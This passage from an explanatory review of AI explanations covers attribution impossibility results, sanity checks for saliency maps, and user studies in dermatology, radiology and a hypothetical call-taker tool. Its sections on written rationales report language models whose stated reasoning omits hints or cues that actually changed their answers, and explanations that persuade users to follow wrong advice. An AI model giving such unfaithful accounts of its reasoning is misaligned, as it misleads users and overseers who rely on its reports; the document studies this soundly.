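| Confusion only | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Shares when both are present | 15 and 20 | 15 and 20 | 15 and 20 |

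The call-taker cannot tell from the shares whether the warning would stay if the patient turned out not to be confused. With the tool or Model B, the estimate would still reach the 10% threshold and the warning would stay, but with Model C it would drop to 3% and the warning would disappear.

The shares for the same patient also change if the developers use the average call as the starting point instead of a record with neither symptom. For example, if 20% of calls involve breathing difficulty and 10% involve confusion, independently of each other, the average estimate is 7.4% and the shares become 12.8 and 19.8 points.

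### The impossibility results

The three models illustrate a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

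"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that for flexible models, including most neural networks, an input's share may reveal nothing about how the output would respond if that input changed. For any combination of share and response, a model exists that has both. Suppose a model uses only the patient's age. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the patient's estimate minus the average estimate, so age's share is that whole difference. If a 74-year-old's estimate equals the average of 5%, age gets a share of zero, whether the estimate would stay at 5% for a 75-year-old or jump to 12%.

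A rule that uses the shares to decide whether an input matters has a guaranteed specificity of at most 1 minus its guaranteed sensitivity, which is no better than guessing. If the rule is sure to catch 80% of the inputs that matter, it may also flag 80% of those that don't.

This is a worst-case result, and it covers inputs with many possible values, such as age, rather than yes-or-no symptoms. To see whether real models behave better, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at small changes around the case sometimes did much better on tabular data,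 but not on images.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again, which can take many runs. They calculate that checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000, even if the output cannot change too abruptly. The simplified call-taker tool needs four. A version with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible records, and testing them all takes the same 1,024 runs as an exact Shapley calculation. Developers who have those results can use them to answer a question such as "would the warning remain?" directly, so they have little reason to average the results into shares.

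Inputs that carry overlapping information create another difficulty. Older patients tend to take more medicines, so one model might rely on age and another, equally accurate, on the number of medicines. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no complete ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be both faithful and stable. An explanation that was true of a model may be false after developers retrain it, even if the model's accuracy is the same.

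### Five tests and what failure looks like

The table applies five tests to the invented call-taker tool.

| Test | What the developers do | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the model | Replace its learned weights with random numbers and explain the same calls again | The screen gives the same reasons as before |
| Change the named inputs | Replace "cannot finish a sentence" with "speaks normally" | The estimate stays at 20% |
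| Repeat with near-identical cases | Change the age from 74 to 75 | The estimate barely moves, but the main reason switches from speech to age |
| Compare methods that should agree | Calculate exact Shapley values and compare them with the software's approximation | The exact values are 15 and 20 points, but the software shows 22 and 13 |
| Plant a shortcut | Train a copy on records in which a meaningless code marks every critical call | The copy's estimates follow the code, but its explanations cite symptoms |

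**Randomising the model.** A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, so an explanation that stays the same after the weights are randomised cannot describe what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to maps that highlight the important parts of an image, randomising the network layer by layer from the output. Maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random.

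Those two methods had produced attractive maps that resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An outline of a bird looks like good evidence for the answer "bird", regardless of what the network used. People who inspected maps by eye also missed partial failures. With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained recognisable after several layers had been randomised, although the map no longer correctly separated evidence for the answer from evidence against it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps numerically.

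The test result can depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

**Changing the inputs.** This test is closest to what the user needs, but it gives wrong answers if done carelessly. Suppose a record contains both "cannot finish a sentence" and "breathing fast", and either is enough for a high estimate. Deleting only one leaves the estimate at 20%, so the developers conclude that neither matters. Deleting both would have lowered it to 6%. Developers should therefore change overlapping inputs together as well as separately.

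Deleting an input to test its effect can also mislead, because the model may have learned to treat a blank entry as information. For example, callers who don't know a patient's age are often strangers in the street, and a model may have learned that such calls are riskier. Deleting the age then tests the effect of a stranger calling rather than the patient's age. Replacing it with a realistic value, such as a younger age, avoids this. The developers should also change inputs that the explanation leaves out. If the postcode never appears as a reason but changing it removes the warning, the explanation has omitted an input that affects the model's output.

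An explanation that changes between two nearly identical calls may still be correct, because the model itself may have a cut-off, for example at 75. Running the model at 73, 74, 75 and 76 will show whether it does.

Explanations can be compared across methods that claim to measure the same thing, or across repeated runs of one method that relies on random sampling. Shapley values and counterfactuals measure different things, so they can't be checked against each other this way. Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model, because both may use the same unsuitable baseline.

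**Planting a shortcut.** When developers plant a shortcut in a model, they know the right answer in advance, so they can easily recognise when an explanation tool fails. Passing is less informative, because the tool may still fail on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied three tools that read a language model's internal activity. Such tools had helped earlier researchers find behaviours planted through extra training. Karvonen and colleagues instead collected behaviours that nobody had planted, and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter them. The agent did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone.

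### Written rationales

A written rationale is more text from the same language model, so it may have little to do with how the model reached its advice. Testers can add something to the input that should not affect the advice, check whether the advice changes, and see whether the rationale mentions the addition.

Suppose a version of the call-taker tool advises passing 200 test calls on. The testers add the line "Caller thinks it is a panic attack" to each record. The advice changes to waiting in 30 calls, but the rationale mentions the caller's opinion in only 6 of them. In the other 24, the call-taker would read a medical argument for waiting without learning that the caller's guess had changed the advice. The testers also need to rerun the unchanged records, because some of the advice may change by chance.

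Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), the 2023 work and a later study found that a hint about the right answer shifts a model's answers even when its written reasoning never mentions the hint.

The problem persists in later models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical examination questions, with a hint claiming that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A subtler cue, placing the correct answer at option B in every worked example, had little effect on any model.

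Some models write reasoning before their visible answer, and this reasoning often mentions influences that the answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. In 55.4% of cases, the preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. Neither mentioned it in only 11.8%. Developers who can see the preliminary reasoning should therefore check it, but it does not help users who see only the answer.

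Hint tests may be too harsh, since any short rationale has to leave things out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In its experiments, one small model mentioned a professor's suggested answer in at least one of 16 rationales for the same question nearly 90% of the time. Two other models stayed below 50%, and sampling more rationales made little difference for other kinds of hint. The distinction matters to someone studying how models reason, but a call-taker sees only one rationale, and an omission that hides the deciding factor misleads them just as a false statement would.

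Other tests start from the reasons the model gives. Afolabi and colleagues removed the stated reasoning steps from the question one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly small models with 150 medical questions. Removing a concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

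These low figures exaggerate the problem, because medical questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. This redundancy may also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. If an easy question has four good clues, the model could lose one and still be right. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models reach correct answers by shortcuts.

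A test from clinical trial recruitment largely avoids this difficulty. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) edited the records of patients whom a language model had judged ineligible for a trial, so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer applied. The most faithful of the language-model systems changed its decision in 65.0% of the usable cases, and another did so in 48.9%. In the rest, the system still rejected the patient after every stated obstacle had been removed. Some of these patients may have had real obstacles that the model had not listed, and the second language model that checked the edited records may have made mistakes. Even so, a patient who relied on the stated reasons would often have been misled about what was keeping them out of the trial.

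### What incorrect explanations do to users

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people in the United States to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Most people know little about architectural styles, so the participants resembled non-expert users of a decision-support tool. They first classified six images alone, then twelve under one of four conditions, and finally six more without help. The AI's advice was always correct, but in the incorrect-explanation group the explanation described features of one of the other styles.

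| Condition (40 people each) | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI-only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| AI with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| AI with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones. They did not do significantly worse than the AI-only group, so the experiment does not establish that an incorrect explanation makes people less accurate than no explanation. The clearest harm was to what people learned, as the incorrect-explanation group afterwards described the styles significantly less well than the AI-only group.

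The paper's abstract also reports that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task themselves. The results do not support that, because the differences in accuracy afterwards could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations that were wrong about architecture, which is different from being wrong about the model. An explanation that misrepresents the model can still be correct about architecture or medicine, and would then be harder to catch. Because the advice was always right, the experiment could not test the more dangerous case of a false explanation persuading someone to follow wrong advice.

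Call-takers could learn the wrong lesson from inaccurate explanations in their tool. A call-taker who reads "aged 74" on hundreds of warnings that actually depended on speech may start to give age too much weight, even when the software is down.

### Whether to explain complex models at all

Researchers draw different conclusions from these failures. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read, rather than complex models with explanations attached. An explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. The four estimates for breathing difficulty and confusion are a readable model, and they show that the symptoms are much more dangerous together, which the Shapley values do not show.

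Opponents reply that no readable model matches complex ones at interpreting scans or speech, and that patients are worse off if a hospital gives up accuracy for clarity. Rudin answers that when the inputs are well defined, a readable model is often just as accurate. That fits the evidence Wang and colleagues cite on simple formulas, and it applies to the call-taker tool, which uses only age and typed answers. Its developers could reasonably prefer a readable points score even if it identified 39 of the 50 critical patients and the complex model identified 40, with the same number of false warnings. But a readable model can still be invalid. The American hospital tool would have been just as biased if it had predicted costs with a one-line formula.

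In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued for relying on thorough validation instead of explanations of single cases. The explanation methods then available could not reliably show a doctor whether a particular output was right, and they could make a wrong one look reasonable. Doctors already prescribe some treatments on the basis of validation, such as paracetamol, which works in trials although scientists still do not fully understand how.

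The difficulty with this position is that validation gives only averages. Knowing that 3 in 10 warnings are right does not help a call-taker work out which three. The call-taker could sometimes tell by seeing the facts that the model used, such as an age of 74 for a patient who is 47. However, the screen can list these facts without estimating how much each one mattered, and the software can rerun the model as soon as the call-taker corrects a mistake. This keeps most of the practical benefit of an explanation and removes most of the risk of giving a false one.

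Explanations are easier to justify for finding faults during development, a use that Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) include in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. A developer can test a lead before acting on it, and following a false one wastes an afternoon. Suppose an attribution suggests that the hypothetical tool relies on which telephone line a call came in on. The developers can switch the line in 1,000 records and see whether the estimates change.

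Missed faults are the weak point, since a developer who sees nothing suspicious may stop looking. Karvonen and colleagues found that the three tools they tested failed, which is a reason for caution. Their own method, which experiments on the model directly, did better. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a language model, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program would produce in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits and do not treat the agent's written account of the cause as established.

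The call-taker tool's developers should try a points score first, and use attributions only to form suspicions that they then test. If they keep the complex model, they should judge its accuracy by validation and separately test the "Because" line on the warning screen, using the text that call-takers will see. That line can be wrong even when the explanation method is correct, for example if the display takes its reasons from last month's version of the model.

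For instance, the developers could take 300 warnings from the silent trial, change each stated reason to a normal value, and check that the warning disappears whenever the screen implies it would. If all 300 pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. If many fail and the developers cannot find out why, they should remove the word "Because" and show only the recorded facts: "Speech: cannot finish a sentence. Age: 74. Correct any mistakes."

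## Whether explanations improve decisions, for experts and non-experts

An explanation can describe the model accurately without helping anyone make better decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers compare people who see the AI's output with an explanation to people who see only the output (the AI-only condition). A comparison with people who have no tool would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. In the architecture experiment, for example, people with correct explanations did almost 32 points better than people without AI, but less than 5 points better than the AI-only group.

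### The average effect across experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants chose between set answers, and the explanations were feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples. Haag expressed the effects as standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

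People scored 0.52 standard deviations higher with AI advice and explanations than with no tool (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants), but only 0.09 higher than with AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these gains would be about 8 points and a little over 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

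Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from faults such as unclear assignment to groups or participants dropped afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in experiments at high risk of bias but 0.05 in those at low risk, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. The better experiments don't establish whether these explanations help at all, but they make a large average benefit unlikely.

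The effects also varied between comparisons, and Haag estimates that about half of this variation was real rather than due to chance (I² = 50%). Most of the real variation came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without them, I² fell to 15%, while the average effect stayed at 0.10. Haag suspects that those five differed in their context but does not establish how.

The type of explanation did not account for the variation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of clinicians. Several of these studies did link examples, and explanations in terms of medical concepts, to better decisions, while attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions of the tool.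 They consider this evidence methodologically fragile, so neither review gives developers a good reason to choose an explanation by its type alone.

Explanations can also have large effects even when their average effect on accuracy is close to zero. If an explanation makes people more willing to follow both correct and incorrect advice, the gains and losses partly cancel out. To detect this, researchers have to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

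### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues did this in two experiments, reported in the 2025 preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Nature Medicine published a revised version in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives results from that version, and they match the preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the mark on the skin in 12 photographs was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and its stated confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

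Without AI, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with AI.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Output and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Output and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Output and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The gains and losses grow together from row to row, as we would expect if the explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI. An explanation that helped people spot mistakes would have reduced the losses.

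The evidence is stronger for the extra harm than for the extra benefit. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more than the output alone did (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The differences in overall accuracy between the four groups could be due to chance.

The written explanations were unlikely to expose the AI's mistakes, because GPT-4V wrote them to support an answer that a separate image classifier had already chosen. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person cannot easily tell whether a mole is asymmetric enough to matter.

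People also trusted the written explanations too much. Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did about 12 points better with a written explanation than with a heat map, and about 9 points better than with similar images. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were correct.

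Xu and colleagues suggest that designers could give the public similar images instead, because comparing images takes more active thought than reading a verdict. In this experiment, when the AI was wrong, similar images reduced people's accuracy less than written explanations did, but more than the output alone.

### When an explanation pays on average

These results make it possible to estimate how accurate an AI must be for its written explanations to raise average accuracy. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right:

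average change = p × change when the AI is right + (1 − p) × change when it is wrong

In the experiment, p was 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. With the written explanation, the average change is 0.83 × 13.4 − 0.17 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. With the output alone, it is about 4.7 points. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p.

| AI accuracy | Output alone | With written explanation | Advantage of explanation |
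|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 | +4.2 |
| 83% | +4.7 | +7.7 | +2.9 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| 58% | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −0.9 |

Compared with the AI's output alone, adding the explanation raises people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. These effects balance when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy, which gives a p of about 58%. At that level, people are less accurate with either version of the tool than without it. The output alone reduces people's accuracy when the AI's accuracy is below about 63%, and the explained version does so below about 61%. On these figures, any tool accurate enough to improve people's accuracy would produce more correct answers on average with the written explanation than without it.

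That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the effects do not change with the AI's accuracy. Users who noticed that a tool was often wrong would probably follow it less, which would reduce both its benefit and its harm. If a tool was right 95% of the time, users might stop checking its answers, and each mistake could do more damage than it did in the experiment.

The other assumption is that all mistakes are equally serious. At 83% accuracy, the AI is right five times as often as it is wrong, so the explanation gains 5 × 4.8 = 24 points for every 6.5 it loses. If mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong were more than about 3.7 times as serious as the others, the explanation would do more harm than good. This could easily happen with skin cancer, since a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to an appointment. Across all four groups, AI improved accuracy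 on harmless moles by 11.1 points but overall accuracy by only 6.1. Since half the images showed melanomas, accuracy on those must have risen by only about 1 point.

An experiment with less accurate AI fits the calculation but is too small to confirm it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

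Explanations did not significantly change accuracy, however persuasive they were. With 80 people in each condition, the experiment could not have detected a 1.4-point advantage. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In an unplanned analysis that separated right predictions from wrong ones, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

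Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance any further, and people took longer to decide after reading them. Marusich and colleagues suspect that people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. If so, a restrained explanation may mislead people more than an exaggerated one.

### Physicians naming skin diseases

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary-care physicians a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with no list to choose from. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

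Without the AI tool, the physicians ranked the right disease first in 11.5% of cases. The tool's output alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the output with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four formats. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. The averages support this, but the 8.1-point difference between the two formats could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

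Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, also wrong, would have been misled without becoming less accurate. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers would have been a better test.

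The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. With AI, they put the right disease first in about a third of cases, although the AI was right in about four-fifths. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may have been a reluctance to follow any advice.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure also depends on ability. Someone who ignores the AI and has a 50% chance of being right about each of the two cases it gets wrong will miss both a quarter of the time, and so count as deferential. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate without AI (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others).

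The one clear benefit of written explanations for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). This could be valuable where unsure physicians can ask a colleague, even if the explanations do not improve their first answers.

When users see the AI's advice may matter too. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, but final accuracy was about the same in either order. In the abstract of the published version, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, Xu and colleagues claim only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Asking people to decide alone first takes time, which some users do not have.

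### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

A third experiment seems to favour explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, with no upper time limit.

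One group worked alone. The others received advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with reasons for and against each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the brief answer. The list of five gave no significant benefit.

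The 7.2-point advantage has a confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 and comes from comparing a group of 23 radiologists with a group of 24. There are also two reasons to doubt that the explanation caused all of the advantage.

- **More accurate advice.** Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, against 15 for the brief answer. One extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.
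- **No true AI-only condition.** The brief answers averaged 63 words and often contained some reasoning. The step-by-step answers averaged 189. The experiment therefore mostly compared a long explanation with a short one.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for the difference in advice by adjusting statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the advantage remained. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the brief answer, a difference that could be due to chance. They note that this restriction also removed cases where the advice mattered most.

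The researchers believe step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, using the first diagnosis on the list of five.

| GPT-4's advice | Brief answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
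| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | No such cases | 63.3% |
| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with GPT-4 just as often after reading step-by-step reasoning as after a brief answer, which suggests the reasoning didn't make mistakes easier to notice. The difference between the two formats was clearest when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. In those cases, more radiologists stayed with the right answer after reading the step-by-step reasoning.

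These percentages are only a rough guide to the radiologists' thinking. The errors in each format occurred on somewhat different cases, which varied in difficulty, and radiologists who reached the same diagnosis independently also count as agreeing. Still, the experiment gives little support to the claim that step-by-step reasoning exposes errors better than a brief answer.

### Expertise, format and task

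The experiments differ most obviously in who took part. Unlike most lay people, radiologists can compare an explanation with years of experience. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu similarly suggests that experts check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

Older experiments show that expertise only partly protects people from bad AI advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

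Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice a biased model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of the conditions correctly. A normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with heat maps as explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps could show that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of an X-ray, but they did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

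Text can persuade physicians too. In the experiment with citations, many gave up a correct answer when the model cited a source for a wrong one. Despite their medical expertise, they took the citation as a sign that the model was right.

Expertise also depends on the task. The primary-care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment were experts in general medicine, but they were close to non-experts at naming these diseases from a photograph, with 11.5% accuracy. Dermatologists are a better test of whether specialists benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% on average with the AI's output alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same dermatologists worked under both conditions, and Haag excluded this design from the meta-analysis because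 people can carry what they learn from one condition into the next.

The format of an explanation can matter even among people with similar expertise. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists agreed with wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses, which resembles normal medical practice, than when it came as step-by-step reasoning. The researchers suggest that seeing five named possibilities made radiologists less likely to think of a sixth.

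The effect of a correct or incorrect suggestion depends on the task. Someone choosing between melanoma and a harmless mole has the right answer as soon as they reject the wrong one, but a physician who rejects "Lyme disease" still has to think of the right disease. A correct suggestion can remind a physician of a disease they know but had not considered. They may not need an explanation to recognise it, which could be why the output alone worked well for primary-care physicians.

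### Whether the user can check the answer

The leading account of these mixed results is that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with people who solved mazes while an AI suggested the exit. In hard mazes, people who could also see the AI's route followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggested exit. In easy mazes, the route made little difference because people could quickly find the way out themselves.

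On this account, users weigh the effort of checking against the expected cost of a mistake:

check if effort of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × cost of following wrong advice

Suppose a user solving a maze with an AI's help expects one suggestion in five to be wrong and would spend ten minutes to avoid a mistake. Checking a suggestion is then worth up to two minutes of the user's time. If the only way to check is to solve the maze alone, which takes five minutes, the user will accept the suggestion without checking. If the AI draws its route and tracing it takes 20 seconds, the user will check and will notice if the route runs through a wall.

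In 2023, the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalized the argument. They held that an explanation improves on the output alone only as far as it lets the user verify the answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. For instance, a feature attribution may show that age contributed 40% of a risk estimate, but the user cannot tell from this whether the estimate is right. This could explain why Haag found such a small average effect.

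The account explains responses to wrong advice less well. If an explanation gives people no way to check an answer, it should have no more effect than the output alone. But lay people in the mole experiment followed wrong advice more when it came with a written explanation. Physicians also abandoned correct answers more often when they saw a citation, even though the citation should have made the model's claim easier to check. The radiologists could have checked each step of GPT-4's reasoning against the scan, but they agreed with its mistakes as often as when it gave a brief answer.

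A likely reason is that explanations can make an answer easier to check, but can also make it sound more credible whether or not anyone checks it. A lay person reading about an irregular border can't use that detail to check the answer, so the explanation can only add credibility. This revised account fits the results better, but it is harder to prove wrong because some mixture of the two effects could fit almost any result. To test it, researchers would have to vary how persuasive an explanation is separately from how easily users can check it.

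Haag prefers a different theory, cognitive fit, which holds that information helps when its form suits the thinking a task requires. For example, a counterfactual might suit someone exploring what would change a result but slow down someone who has to classify a case quickly. The theory is plausible, but the experiments in the meta-analysis rarely measured fit, so for now it is little help in predicting which explanation will work.

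The persuasion effect is a reason for the call-taker tool to give explanations that call-takers can check during the call. The table uses invented figures to compare how many of the tool's 135 warnings call-takers follow when they see the output alone and when they also see one of two explanations.

| What the screen shows | Right warnings followed | False warnings followed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 32 of 40 | 57 of 95 |
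| Warning and "Breathlessness at this age can mean heart failure" | 36 of 40 | 76 of 95 |
| Warning and "Cannot finish a sentence; aged 74" | 36 of 40 | 38 of 95 |

With the medical argument, call-takers send 4 more critical patients to a nurse at once but also make 19 more unnecessary transfers. If the centre accepts nine unnecessary transfers for each critical patient found, the net benefit is equivalent to finding about 2 more patients (4 − 19 ÷ 9). If it accepts only two unnecessary transfers per patient, the argument does more harm than good (4 − 19 ÷ 2 = −5.5). The checkable facts help under either policy, because call-takers notice when a recorded fact does not match what they hear. The two explanations would score equally on a test that counted only the critical patients sent to a nurse.

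## What happens when users have little time

Participants in the dermatology and radiology experiments had no deadline. The hypothetical call-taker has 90 seconds and other callers waiting, so an explanation that helps an unhurried reader may not help under that time pressure.

### Four ways to run short of time

Deadlines, queues, interruptions and high stakes can all put users under time pressure. A deadline limits how long the user can spend on a case. A queue sets no fixed limit, but every extra second makes someone else wait. Interruptions split up the available time, and the user has to remember where they were. High stakes don't reduce the time available, but the prospect of losing money or harming a patient can make people hurry or take more care.

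An explanation that takes 15 seconds to read is useless to a call-taker with 10 seconds left before a deadline. If the only constraint is a queue, the call-taker can read it, and reading the explanations for all 27 warnings the invented centre gets each day would take about seven minutes. A call-taker who is interrupted halfway through an explanation may have to start again.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested lay people online under time pressure, as did *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested pathologists, and Blomberg and colleagues worked with Copenhagen's dispatchers on live calls. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) set no deadline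 but measured how long people spent on different explanations.

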